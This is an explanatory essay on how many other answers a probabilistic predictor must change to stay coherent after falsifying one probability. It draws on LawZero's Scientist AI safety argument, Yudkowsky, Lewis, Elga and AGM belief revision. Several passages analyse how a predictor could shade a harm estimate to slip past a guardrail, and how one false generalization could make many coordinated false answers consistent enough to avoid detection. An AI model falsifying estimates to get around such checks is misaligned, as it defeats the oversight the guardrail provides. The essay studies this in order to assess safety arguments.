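# How many other answers must change when a predictor falsifies one probability

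## What it means to falsify one probability, and what is being counted

A probabilistic predictor takes a statement and returns its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is building one that should accept almost any factual statement in ordinary language. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates it with the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. LawZero plans to demonstrate the first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine piece *How to keep AI in check?*

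A predictor falsifies a probability when it outputs a number that differs from its best estimate, such as 0.5 when its best estimate is 0.8. Many of its other wrong answers would be ordinary errors, caused by too little data or computing. One false number might require no other answers to change, or ten, or ten thousand, depending on how the statements are related, which questions people ask the predictor, and what counts as a change.

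### A polluted river

In an invented example, a factory stands upstream of a village, and one of the factory's valves may be faulty. A faulty valve makes it more likely that the factory released solvent into the river. Solvent in the river tends to kill fish and can seep into the village wells, and contaminated wells make people ill. Meanwhile, somebody in another town tosses a fair coin.

| | Statement | Probability, given its cause | Honest answer |
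|---|---|---|---|
| V | The valve is faulty | (no cause in the example) | 0.4 |
| A | The factory released solvent into the river | 0.95 with V, 0.7 without | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.80 |
| B | Fish died | 0.9 with A, 0.1 without | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| C | The wells are contaminated | 0.6 with A, 0.1 without | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 |
| D | Villagers fell ill | 0.3 with C, 0.05 without | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175 |
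| U | The coin landed heads | (no cause in the example) | 0.5 |

The third column gives conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of one statement given that another is true or given that it is false. For example, P(B given A) is 0.9. The honest answers in the last column are averages of these, weighted by how likely each case is.

The example can be drawn as a network with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Arrows run from V to A, from A to both B and C, and from C to D. U has no arrows. The missing arrows also carry information. The valve affects the fish only through the solvent, so once we know whether the factory released any solvent, the state of the valve doesn't change the probability of dead fish.

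### Shading and coherence

A predictor shades a proposition when it reports a probability different from its honest estimate. In the example, the predictor shades A by reporting 0.5 when its honest estimate is 0.8. δ is the reported probability minus the honest one, here −0.3.

This report uses "honest" in the narrow sense given in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the theory behind LawZero's system. An honest answer follows from the prior assumptions, the data and the model, and is not influenced by the effects it will have once somebody reads it. It can still be badly wrong. An answer can also be shaded without a motive. A software bug could change 0.8 to 0.5 just as a hidden goal could, and the arithmetic afterwards would be the same.

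A set of answers is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Suppose the predictor shades A to 0.5 but still gives 0.2 for "the factory did not release solvent". These answers are incoherent because the two probabilities must add up to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected incoherence to betting. If each answer is the price of a ticket that pays 1 euro when the statement is true, a gambler can buy the ticket on A for 0.50 and the ticket on not-A for 0.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the gambler spends 0.70 and collects 1.00 whatever happened at the factory. In 1931 de Finetti proved that a list of prices rules out such a sure loss for the seller exactly when it extends to a probability distribution. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, proves the theorem with little more than high-school mathematics and stresses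 that the addition rule for probabilities follows from the betting condition.

Coherence concerns only whether a predictor's answers fit together. A predictor whose honest estimate for A is not 0.5 could still report 0.5 for both A and not-A, adjust every other answer to match, and be coherent. *De Finetti Coherence and Logical Consistency* (Dickey, Eaton and Sudderth, 2009) treats the logical consistency of a collection of assertions as a special case of coherence in de Finetti's sense.

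A change in another answer is forced if the whole set of answers would be incoherent without it. The simplest example is moving not-A from 0.2 to 0.5. This change arises only if someone asks about not-A, so any count of forced changes needs a query set, meaning the questions whose answers are compared. The query set may include conditional questions ("how likely are fish deaths, given that the factory released solvent?"), and the count depends a good deal on whether it does. Bengio and colleagues use only conditional questions. Each query is a pair (x, y), the predictor returns the probability of y given x, and the query family is a fixed collection of such pairs, of bounded length. Such collections get large quickly. The river example has only six statements, but asking about each one while supposing each of the other five true, supposing it false or leaving it open already gives 6 × 3⁵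 = 1,458 questions.

### Why the number matters

The count matters mainly because a safety argument depends on it. Bengio and colleagues want to show that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In their design, the predictor also works as a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent and the chance that telling the user leads to harm at 30 percent, so the system withholds the 55 percent estimate. A predictor is dangerous if its answers, even with this guardrail, raise the odds of the harm by more than the designers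 allow. The main concern is therefore a falsified harm estimate that is too low.

The argument first restricts itself to harms that require many such underestimates, or very large ones. The false reassurances would have to be consistent with each other and with whatever cover story explains them, across many queries or users. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot look up what it answered before. The trained function would have to contain the pattern of false answers from the start.

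Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures their overall disagreement with the honest answers. Within any narrow band, predictors can be wrong in a vast number of ways, and only a few of these form the pattern that a particular harmful plan requires. Training rewards fit to a fixed dataset and never the consequences of an answer, so it gives no signal favouring that pattern. The theorem states that the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at random initialization, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument without mathematics, saying that a persistent goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which a randomly initialized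 network is unlikely to make by chance.

An appendix to the theorem quantifies this rarity using two numbers. The first, m_H, is the effective number of independent deviations that must occur together for the harm H to happen. The second, d_B, is the number of independent ways in which predictors in a band B can differ, which is roughly the number of possible queries. A predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one axis for every query. In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and the m_H directions that matter for the harm account for an average share m_H/d_B of its squared length. For a predictor to be dangerous, that share must be much larger than average. With 100 critical directions out of a million, the average share is 0.01 percent, and by the appendix's inequality the chance of reaching even 1 percent is below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰.

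Under the general bound, dangerous predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible queries grows. Some corrections work the other way, allowing for several patterns that would do the harm, a lopsided initialization, and accidental help from training. Bengio and colleagues expect these corrections to stay small relative to the main term because they depend on the particular harm, not on the whole space of queries.

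Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved turns with each user, for a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

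The independence looks doubtful, because ten thousand false reassurances need not be ten thousand separate errors. Suppose a predictor's model of the world contains one false generalization, that long conversations with a chatbot never make anyone more vulnerable. It would then coherently misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. Since m_H counts only independent deviations, it might then be close to 1. The appendix allows for this, since its bound weakens, and can collapse, if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors of equal loss already vary a lot. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet formally established the rarity for a specific scenario.

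If one false answer forces many others to change, the falsehood adds more to training loss and there are more places to catch it. But because the other errors depend on the first, the whole set of errors may be almost as likely as the first one alone.

The paper also limits its argument to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction. Its announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. Yet in the toxin case, lowering a single harm estimate from 30 percent to nearly zero would let the answer through. If no other answer has to change with that estimate, an argument from the rarity of coordinated errors offers no protection. If other answers do have to change, the one falsehood involves many deviations, and at least part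 of the argument applies again. Defending a different step, Bengio and colleagues write that fixing one factual variable "propagates consistency pressure across the entire dataset", which would favour the second possibility. Their theorem does not settle whether such pressure actually forces other answers to change, or how many.

### Three different counts

"How many other answers change?" can mean at least three things, which give different counts even in the river example. The query set here is the six statements, without conditional questions for now, and the predictor reports a probability of 0.5 for A instead of 0.8.

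One count is the smallest number of other answers that must change to keep the whole set coherent. Here it is zero, because a distribution that treats the six statements as independent can give A a probability of 0.5 and keep the old values for V, B, C, D and U. Conditional questions raise the count. If the list also includes P(B given A) = 0.9 and P(B given not-A) = 0.1, then setting A to 0.5 implies a probability of 0.5 for B (fish deaths), where the old answer was 0.74. At least one of the three answers about B must change. Coherence alone does not determine which, so often no particular answer has to change.

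Another count is the number of other answers that change when the falsehood is carried through. Carrying it through means changing the probability of A while keeping every probability conditional on A and every probability conditional on not-A. In the example, the probability of the release changes, but the predictor's picture of how solvent, fish and wells interact stays the same. Every answer correlated with A then changes. This includes the answer about the valve, even though the valve comes before the release in the causal order, because a less likely release makes a valve fault less likely too. Four of the five other answers change, and only the answer about the coin stays the same.

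These two counts are easy to confuse. The claim that one falsehood requires many others is about the first count, while a list of everything that would be different if the factory had been less likely to release solvent is relevant only to the second.

The remaining count starts from the carried-through revision and includes only changes larger than a detection threshold, ε. With ε at 0.05, the count falls from four to three, because the probability of illness in the village moves by less than 0.04. A predictor's number format sets a minimum for ε. An output of ten binary digits moves in steps of about 0.001, and rounding removes anything finer. In practice ε has to be larger, because a forced change smaller than the usual misfit between the predictor's answers would not stand out. Bengio and colleagues accept that some misfit will remain, since a real predictor will never match a consistent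 distribution exactly.

The scale used to measure ε also matters. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 is a change of 0.009, which a threshold of 0.05 would ignore. But the guardrail works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and on that scale the drop is as large as one from 0.5 to 0.09. When a harm's honest probability is already low, a count in plain probabilities can miss the change that gets an answer past the guardrail.

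## The argument that every truth is tied to others

The number of answers a falsehood affects depends on how many other things its subject is tied to. *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, is the best-known informal argument that such ties are everywhere. The essay is about people who lie to other people, and it concludes that no one short of a god can tell a perfect lie without risk.

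### A pebble and a business trip

The argument starts from the lawfulness of nature. Causes leave marks on their effects, and somebody who knows the laws can reason back from the marks to the causes. In Yudkowsky's example, a pebble's crystals formed under gravity, so a clever enough observer could learn something from them about the mass of the planet, and something from the pebble's mix of elements about how the planet formed. If a man hands a geologist a pebble and falsely says he found it on the beach at Half Moon Bay in California, his claim also has implications for the pebble's minerals and wear. The geologist might object straight away that it is the wrong kind of rock for that coast, or that the surf would have worn it smoother.

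Yudkowsky says he knows too little geology to say which mark would give the liar away, and his point is that the liar doesn't know either. To make the lie safe, the liar would have to find every fact that conflicts with it and prepare a story for each, but he can only do this for the facts he thinks of. For example, courts have convicted rapists years after the crime on evidence they didn't know they could leave.

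The essay also includes a conversation in which one lie leads to others. Someone explains an absence by claiming to have been on a business trip. When the questioner asks what the trip was about, the liar says it was a confidential negotiation with a major client. The questioner is delighted that the liar now gets to join such negotiations and wants to call the boss to say thank you, so the liar has to add that the boss is out of the office.

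Each new lie in this conversation answers a question, so a less curious questioner would have heard only one lie. The original lie also didn't need to involve a major client. A dull trade fair would have worked as well, and it would have given no one a reason to call the boss with thanks. The liar chose a cover story with ties to other facts, and one of those ties nearly exposed the lie.

Yudkowsky doesn't say that every lie grows like this, and the essay gives no number. It concludes that lying is risky because a liar cannot tell in advance how many other facts will need falsifying. This conclusion depends on human ignorance and may not apply to a predictor that has learned more geology than its questioner. But the pebble contradicts the claim about the beach whether a person or a predictor makes it.

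### Everything, or only some things

On the strongest reading, every truth bears on every other, and one false answer would spoil them all. Yudkowsky opens with quotations from E. E. Smith's Lensman novels, in which a sufficiently competent mind can reconstruct a whole universe from one object, but he rejects most of this claim. He argues that a pebble does not determine the Earth's continents, countries or politics, because other planets could produce the same pebble. At most, it would determine the laws of physics.

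Yudkowsky puts the Moon's acceleration from a penny on Earth at about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. This is right for a one-gram coin, but a US cent weighs 2.5 grams and pulls correspondingly harder. Acting on a motionless Moon for a year, the one-gram coin's pull would move it by less than the width of a proton. So in a sense everything affects everything, but an astronomer could not tell from the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails, since Yudkowsky puts the influence far below thermal noise and quantum uncertainty. The effect the astronomer would need to detect is even smaller, because the penny pulls on the Moon whichever way it lands, and only the difference between the two pulls would be of any use. If turning the coin over shifts its centre of mass by a tenth of a millimetre, the pull changes by one part in two trillion.

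Yudkowsky defends a much weaker claim than the Lensman view. He holds that everything has inferential ties to something, that some ties are far stronger than others, and that the ones strong enough to notice form something like a network. The river example is such a network, with a few arrows and a coin that connects to nothing.

Two facts can be tied even if neither influences the other. A reader of the essay gives the example of two shuffled cards that travel, unseen, to opposite ends of the galaxy in two spaceships. Whoever turns over one card learns what the other is, even if no signal could pass between the ships. Likewise, the fish and the wells don't affect each other, but news of dead fish raises the probability that the wells are contaminated, because solvent would explain both.

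Yudkowsky had defined "entangled" a year earlier in *What is Evidence?* (2007). Two things are entangled when links of cause and effect bring them into correlated states, as when light bounces off an untied shoelace, enters somebody's eye and produces the belief that the shoelace is untied. This sense is unrelated to quantum entanglement. If the same light falls on a rock, the rock ends up much the same whether the lace was tied or not, so it is poor evidence about the lace. Similarly, a machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers is useless if it also beeps at losing ones. The penny's pull on the Moon is almost as useless as evidence.

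The technical version of the definition uses mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears, on average, when we learn another. For a yes-or-no statement with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. In the river example, the honest probability of dead fish is 0.74, and its uncertainty is 0.83 bits. Learning whether the factory released solvent would move the probability to 0.9 or to 0.1, and either would leave 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the release and the fish is the difference, 0.36 bits. Between the release and illness in the village it is only 0.015 bits, since ties tend to weaken along a chain, and between the release and the coin it is zero.

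This gives the essay's sparse network a precise meaning and connects it to the number of answers that must change. If a predictor misstates the probability of A and adjusts its other answers to match, its answer about another statement stays the same exactly when the mutual information between that statement and A is zero.

But a list of entangled pairs can still miss a connection, as a puzzle in the comments under *What is Evidence?* shows. Two cards from a shuffled deck lie face down, and a being called Omega, which always keeps its promises, has promised to build a monument on the Moon if and only if their colours match. The probability of a match is 25/51, or about 0.49. It stays the same after the right-hand card is turned over, whatever its colour, so that card and the monument have no mutual information. Suppose a predictor falsely raises its probability that the right-hand card is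 red from 0.5 to 0.9 and adjusts its other answers to fit. Its probability for the monument stays at 0.49, but its probability for the monument given that the left-hand card is red rises from 0.49 to 0.90. Someone who checked facts only two at a time would miss this change and conclude that the falsehood was isolated.

### What the critics said

Several readers thought that Yudkowsky had overestimated how closely truths are tied together. One pointed out that electromagnetism holds a pebble together and gravity plays almost no part in its structure, so a quite different law of gravity could change the history of galaxies and leave the pebble the same. Another reader answered that without gravity there would have been no stars or planets, and so no pebbles. That is true, but the objection was about a different law of gravity, not the absence of gravity. I think the objector has the stronger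 argument. A pebble rules out some laws of gravity but is consistent with many others, and a false claim that one of those others holds would conflict with observations of galaxies but not with any answer about pebbles.

The geological example was also mistaken. In a follow-up, *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a liar who picks up a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach. A geologist replied in the comments that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, and that geologists could not tell the two apart, though they could recognize a pebble from a mountain. Yudkowsky put the correction in a footnote and added "Case in point", presumably because it showed how little most of us know about what ties pebbles to places. But that ignorance had made the lie look riskier than it was. If we don't know the ties, we may overestimate them as easily as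 underestimate them, so our ignorance is not evidence that there are many.

The first commenter under *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* complained that people get away with blatant lies all the time because hardly anybody checks. Yudkowsky replied that people underrate the benefits of honesty because they involve unknown unknowns and rare, extreme events. Someone else mentioned the digital trails that future technology will be able to follow. The complaint is fair about human conversation, but it concerns detection, and a conflict between two claims exists whether or not anybody looks for it. A predictor is also much easier to check than a person. Few people would call the boss to verify every business trip, but a program can ask a predictor thousands of related questions if somebody has thought of which ones to ask.

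Lies about one's own mind are harder to catch. One reader remarked that people can lie almost flawlessly about why they did something, especially when the real motive was vague. Another had already raised the case of an AI that falsely denies having acquired a goal of destroying humanity, and saw no way to detect the lie from outside until the AI acted on the goal. Yudkowsky does say in his essay that evidence of a lie survives in the liar's brain and that better brain scans might find it. Finding it that way would mean examining the liar's internal workings, and comparing the liar's answers with each other would not help.

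*Dark Side Epistemology* also adds something to the original argument that matters for counting. Creationists who want to argue plausibly that somebody designed the human body would have to misdescribe the retina, the brain, the weak bonds that hold proteins together, and nearly everything else that biologists know about it. Most creationists, Yudkowsky says, avoid this by misdescribing the theory of evolution. They leave the facts alone and change the general law that connects them. To protect that, they then misdescribe what scientists mean by "theory", and so they move from facts to laws to rules of reasoning. (The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held, in the same spirit, that any belief can survive contrary evidence if its holder changes enough others.)

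A single false generalization can therefore replace a long list of false particulars, as in the chatbot example, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors. A changed law of evolution also gives wrong answers about antibiotic resistance and influenza, which the original lie about human bodies did not require.

### Erasing the press of a button

Philosophers had worked on a related problem for a different reason. We readily say that if things were different now, the future would be different, but we don't usually say that the past would have been different too. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), David Lewis tried to explain why without assuming from the start that the past and future differ. He imagined a deterministic world in which President Nixon has a button that automatically launches every nuclear missile, but he never presses it. Lewis asked what would have to change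 for Nixon to press it.

According to Lewis, very little has to change for Nixon to press the button and cause a nuclear holocaust. A few extra neurons fire in his brain, in a tiny violation of the laws of nature, and everything afterwards follows lawfully. Much more has to change if Nixon presses the button and the rest of history goes on as if he hadn't. A second tiny violation can stop the missiles by making the signal vanish in the wire, but Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warm, and light carrying the image of his finger is on its way into space. Removing all of these traces takes a large number of separate violations, because erasing a current in a wire, rearranging the magnetized grains on a tape and altering Nixon's memory each require different changes.

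Lewis explains the difference by the asymmetry of overdetermination. A determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, suffices for the fact. Events occasionally have two determinants in their past, as when two bullets pierce a heart at once. But Lewis suggests that in a world like ours, almost every event has a very large number of determinants in its future, because it leaves many varied traces and many separate combinations of them would each suffice. The argument requires only that these traces exist, even if most are too small or too scattered for anyone to read. Lewis presents the asymmetry as a fact about our part of the universe that could be false elsewhere, such as in a world with one atom, where covering up a change would be as easy as making it.

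Lying about the past is similar to cleaning up after Nixon. A person can deny an event with one false statement, but each independent set of traces is still evidence that it happened.

Adam Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, showed that Lewis's claim is too strong. At 8:00 a woman named Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it is cooked. If we run the laws backwards from the exact state of the world at 8:05, heat flows out of the egg into the pan, vibrations in the pan and the air converge, and together they throw the egg back up into its shell. This happens only because the motions of a huge number of molecules are very precisely coordinated. Of the microscopic states that look the same as the one at 8:05, only a minute share have such a history, and they are thinly scattered among the rest, so shifting a few molecules in the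 pan destroys the coordination. If we run the laws backwards from the altered state, the egg sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots.

In the ordinary direction of time, this is a history in which nobody cracked an egg. The egg began as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan, gradually became fresher and warmer, and by 8:05 looked freshly cooked. Gretta still remembers cracking it, and a neighbour's film would show her doing so. All of these traces are false, yet a small change after the event was enough to produce them. Elga finds the same sensitivity in many everyday processes that never run backwards by themselves, such as milk mixing into coffee or a glass shattering. He concludes that traces of an event fall far short of guaranteeing that it took place.

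I think this refutes overdetermination in Lewis's strict sense but barely weakens the practical point. Coherence doesn't rule out an egg un-rotting itself, though nobody should take that possibility seriously. A predictor can therefore deny that Gretta cracked the egg and keep every answer about the pan, her memory and the film, as long as it changes its answer to "how likely is it that she cracked the egg, given this film?"

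### Past events and forecasts

Geologists and palaeontologists depend on the weaker, statistical form of Lewis's asymmetry. *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* (Cleland 2013) uses it to defend the historical sciences against the charge that they are inferior to experimental ones. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, debris, lava and a crater, and any of a huge number of small subsets of these traces is enough to show that it happened. Volcanologists can therefore be confident that an enormous eruption took place at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago. The next eruption of Vesuvius is much harder to infer, even if it is imminent, because it depends on many conditions and nobody understands all of them.

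Her main example is the meteorite that struck at the end of the Cretaceous, when the dinosaurs died out. The evidence includes:

- a worldwide layer of sediment rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, with up to 1,000 times the background level at some North American sites;
- quartz grains with a pattern of fractures otherwise known only from nuclear test sites and meteor craters;
- a huge crater of the right age in Yucatán;
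- fossil pollen from flowering plants that stops at the layer, with fern spores above it. Ferns are quick to colonize devastated land.

Suppose that a predictor is 99 percent sure of one of these findings, T, and puts the probability of an impact, given T, at 95 percent. The probability of the impact, A, must then satisfy

P(A) ≥ P(A given T) × P(T) = 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94.

The probability of the impact cannot be above 0.95 either, because only 1 percent is left to add. If the predictor falsely lowers that probability to 0.5, it has to change its answer about T or its answer about the impact given T. The same is true of every other finding that supports the impact as strongly by itself. If there are k such findings, and the query set asks about each finding and about the impact given that finding, at least k other answers have to change. This is a probabilistic version of Lewis's overdetermination,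 and Elga's egg is not a counterexample to it.

For a forecast the limits are usually looser. Suppose a predictor gives a drought a 0.5 chance, and gives an outbreak of violence next year a 0.4 chance if the drought comes. These two answers allow any overall probability of violence between 0.2 and 0.7, so the predictor could report 0.6 instead of an honest 0.3 without changing either. The probability of violence without a drought would settle the overall figure, but the predictor could change that answer too, and few established facts would contradict it.

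So a false claim about a well-recorded past event will typically conflict with more facts than a false forecast will. The difference comes from the number of strong ties, and whether an event is past or future is only a rough guide to that number. Lewis remarks that we know a great deal about the future and are ignorant of much of the past. A false date for the next solar eclipse would conflict with the known orbits of the Earth and the Moon, and through them with centuries of observations, but a false answer about what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday would conflict with nothing we know.

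The toxin guardrail needs both sorts of answer. It needs an estimate of whether certain steps would yield 5 grams of a toxin, which is partly a question about chemistry, so a false answer should conflict with many facts about reactions and yields. It also needs a forecast of whether telling this particular user would lead to harm, and the predictor barely knows that user. Falsifying this forecast would probably require changing fewer other answers. A single outcome would not expose the false forecast either, since harm can also follow an honest estimate of 5 percent, so exposing the bias would take many such forecasts.

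### Records that nobody can read

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how many copies of a record an ordinary event can leave, using the example of a grain of dust one micrometre across in sunlight. Every photon that bounces off the grain carries away a little information about the grain's position. After one microsecond, the scattered light contains about 100 million separate portions that would each be enough to locate the grain almost completely, and this number grows in proportion to time. Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, gives the same figure and concludes, much as Lewis does, that so much copying makes the record extremely hard to undo.

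The figure comes from a model, not a laboratory measurement. The model also assumes that the object is much smaller than the wavelength of the light. A grain of one micrometre is about two wavelengths of visible light across, so 100 million is a rough indication at best. The number of copies also depends on the direction of the light. Under perfectly even light from all sides, Riedel and Zurek find no redundant copies, because the photons' directions are already completely mixed and cannot store anything new. In their follow-up, *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination* (2011), Riedel and Zurek found that light sources covering more of the sky leave fewer copies.

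Even where the copies exist, an observer may be unable to use them. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, points out that the calculations apply to objects smaller than a virus, and that the information is in tiny shifts of the light's phase, which human eyes cannot detect. Larger objects do leave readable records, in the colour and brightness of the light they scatter. But a hundred million copies are useless to an observer who can't measure phase, or who can't overtake light that left the Earth in 1974. A predictor that answers questions in ordinary language is in much the same situation. Almost no plausible query is about the phase of a photon, so those copies add almost nothing to the number of answers that must change.

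Durable records are much scarcer. Strasberg cites a range of between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million for the share of all the Tyrannosaurus rex that ever lived that fossil hunters have recovered. It would be difficult to deny that the species existed, but one could say almost anything about where a particular animal slept on a particular night without contradicting the fossils. Ties to other truths therefore protect a truth about the past mostly at the level of detail that the surviving records preserve.

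Decay also makes it easier to invent an event than to deny one. Someone who makes up an ancient impact can always say that the evidence is gone, whereas denying the end-Cretaceous impact means explaining the iridium. When the palaeontologist Peter Ward looked for ammonites, extinct relatives of the squid, just below the end-Cretaceous layer in Spain, the nearest he found was 10 metres below it, as if they had died out long before the impact. A short way up the coast, in France, he found them within a metre of it. Cleland uses cases like this to argue that failing to find a trace counts for little. Erosion has removed most of the exposed rock of that age, and if the meteorite had landed in the ocean, the crater would probably have disappeared with the sea floor.

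Somebody must also have found the records that connect an event to other facts. Before 1980, palaeontologists had a long list of explanations for the extinction, including disease, climate change and a nearby supernova, but no strong evidence for any of them. The iridium was already in the rock, but a predictor trained on everything people had written by 1979 could have moved its probability for the impact to almost any value without changing many other answers. A predictor trained a few decades later would have had to change many more.

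The number of records can also be misleading. Strasberg constructs a case in which each of many quantum bits, read singly, is an almost perfect record of an event. The bits are also perfect copies of each other, so when one is wrong they are all wrong, and reading a second adds nothing. The same is true of a hundred newspaper articles that all repeat one agency report. A predictor that denies the event may have to change its answers about all hundred articles, but the single assumption that the agency made a mistake would account for every change.

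## Logical dependence: which beliefs must go when one is denied

A predictor that denies an event often has a choice about which other answers to change. Logicians have studied choices like this since the 1980s in a simpler setting without probabilities, where a person either believes a sentence or doesn't. The dominant theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces it partly to Alchourrón and Makinson's work on changes in legal codes. Giving up a belief, like repealing a law, achieves nothing if the remaining ones still imply it.

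### The AGM theory

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logical consequence, so it contains every sentence that follows from its members. No one believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as the set of sentences a person is committed to believing. The idealization matters little here, because a predictor's answers must already meet the same requirement to be coherent.

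There are three ways to change K:

- Expansion adds a sentence p, along with everything that now follows, and removes nothing. In symbols, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn stands for "all the logical consequences of".
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. Since other sentences in K may imply p, some of those usually have to go too.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

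Levi's formula for revision is K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p. To come to believe that the factory released no solvent, we first stop believing that it did, a step called contraction, and then add the denial. Adding the denial is mechanical, so only the contraction is difficult.

AGM lists conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable method of revision should meet, and more than one method can meet them. The revised set must be closed under consequence, contain p, and contain nothing that K and p together don't imply. If p is compatible with K, revision is the same as expansion. The result must be consistent unless p contradicts itself, and it must depend on the content of p, not its wording. Two supplementary postulates constrain how revision by "p and q" relates to revision by p.

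The postulates for contraction are similar, but they include Recovery, a rule against needless losses. It requires that if we remove p and then put it back, all the old beliefs return. Recovery is the most disputed postulate. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source then says that she had a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

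Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also described how to carry out a contraction. Their procedure starts with every subset of K that is as large as it can be without implying p, selects the best of these subsets, and keeps only the sentences that all the selected subsets share. They proved that different choices of "best" yield exactly the contractions that satisfy the six basic postulates.

### Why counting lost consequences fails

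We can't compare denials by counting the sentences that leave K, because the count is infinite for every belief that isn't a truth of logic, including those about the solvent and the coin toss. Suppose K contains A, "the factory released solvent into the river", and take any unrelated sentence q, such as "Caesar disliked figs". Since K contains A, it also contains "A or q" and "A or not-q". These two sentences together imply A, so removing A means removing at least one of them. The same argument works for every other choice of q, and a language with an unlimited stock of unrelated sentences provides infinitely many.

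The number of beliefs that must go is still very large when the language is finite. Someone with an opinion on all six statements in the river example accepts one of 64 possible combinations of true and false. Each proposition the six statements can express is determined by the combinations in which it is true, so there are 2⁶⁴ propositions, and this person believes half of them. If they switch to a different combination, they lose every proposition that is true in the old one and false in the new one, which is 2⁶² propositions, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The number is the same whether they change their mind about one of the six statements or all of them.

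### Belief bases

Most of those lost propositions are by-products nobody would want to keep for their own sake. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", but only because of the first belief. A belief base is a finite list of only the sentences that somebody holds in their own right, and changes apply to this list. Derived beliefs disappear automatically when the remaining sentences no longer imply them.

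Two people can hold the same beliefs on different bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers Ms Smith's vote from his belief about the party and his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

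The size of a change therefore depends on how we write the list. If we write six premises as one conjunction, removing that one item removes all six. For a predictor, a natural list is the set of statements in the query set that it affirms. In this all-or-nothing setting, the number of forced changes is the smallest number of those statements that the predictor must stop affirming once it denies A.

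### Counting separate derivations

Suppose that the list for the polluted river is as follows.

| | Affirmed statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The factory's solvent tank lost 400 litres overnight |
| 2 | If the tank lost 400 litres overnight, the factory released solvent into the river |
| 3 | The dead fish contained the solvent |
| 4 | If the dead fish contained the solvent, the factory released solvent into the river |
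| 5 | The night log records a release |
| 6 | If the night log records a release, the factory released solvent into the river |
| 7 | The coin landed heads |

A follows from 1 and 2, from 3 and 4, and from 5 and 6. Dropping only statement 1 doesn't remove A, because 3 and 4 still imply it, as do 5 and 6. At least one statement from each pair has to go, so the minimum is three. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose those three, and none of them involves dropping the statement about the coin.

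Each of these pairs is a kernel, meaning a set of sentences that implies A but would no longer imply it if any member were missing. To stop a base from implying A, we must remove at least one sentence from each of its kernels. The removed sentences then form what computer scientists call a hitting set of the kernels. Removing such a set is also enough, because any base that implies A contains a kernel. We can find one by discarding sentences one at a time for as long as the rest still imply A, then taking the sentences that remain.

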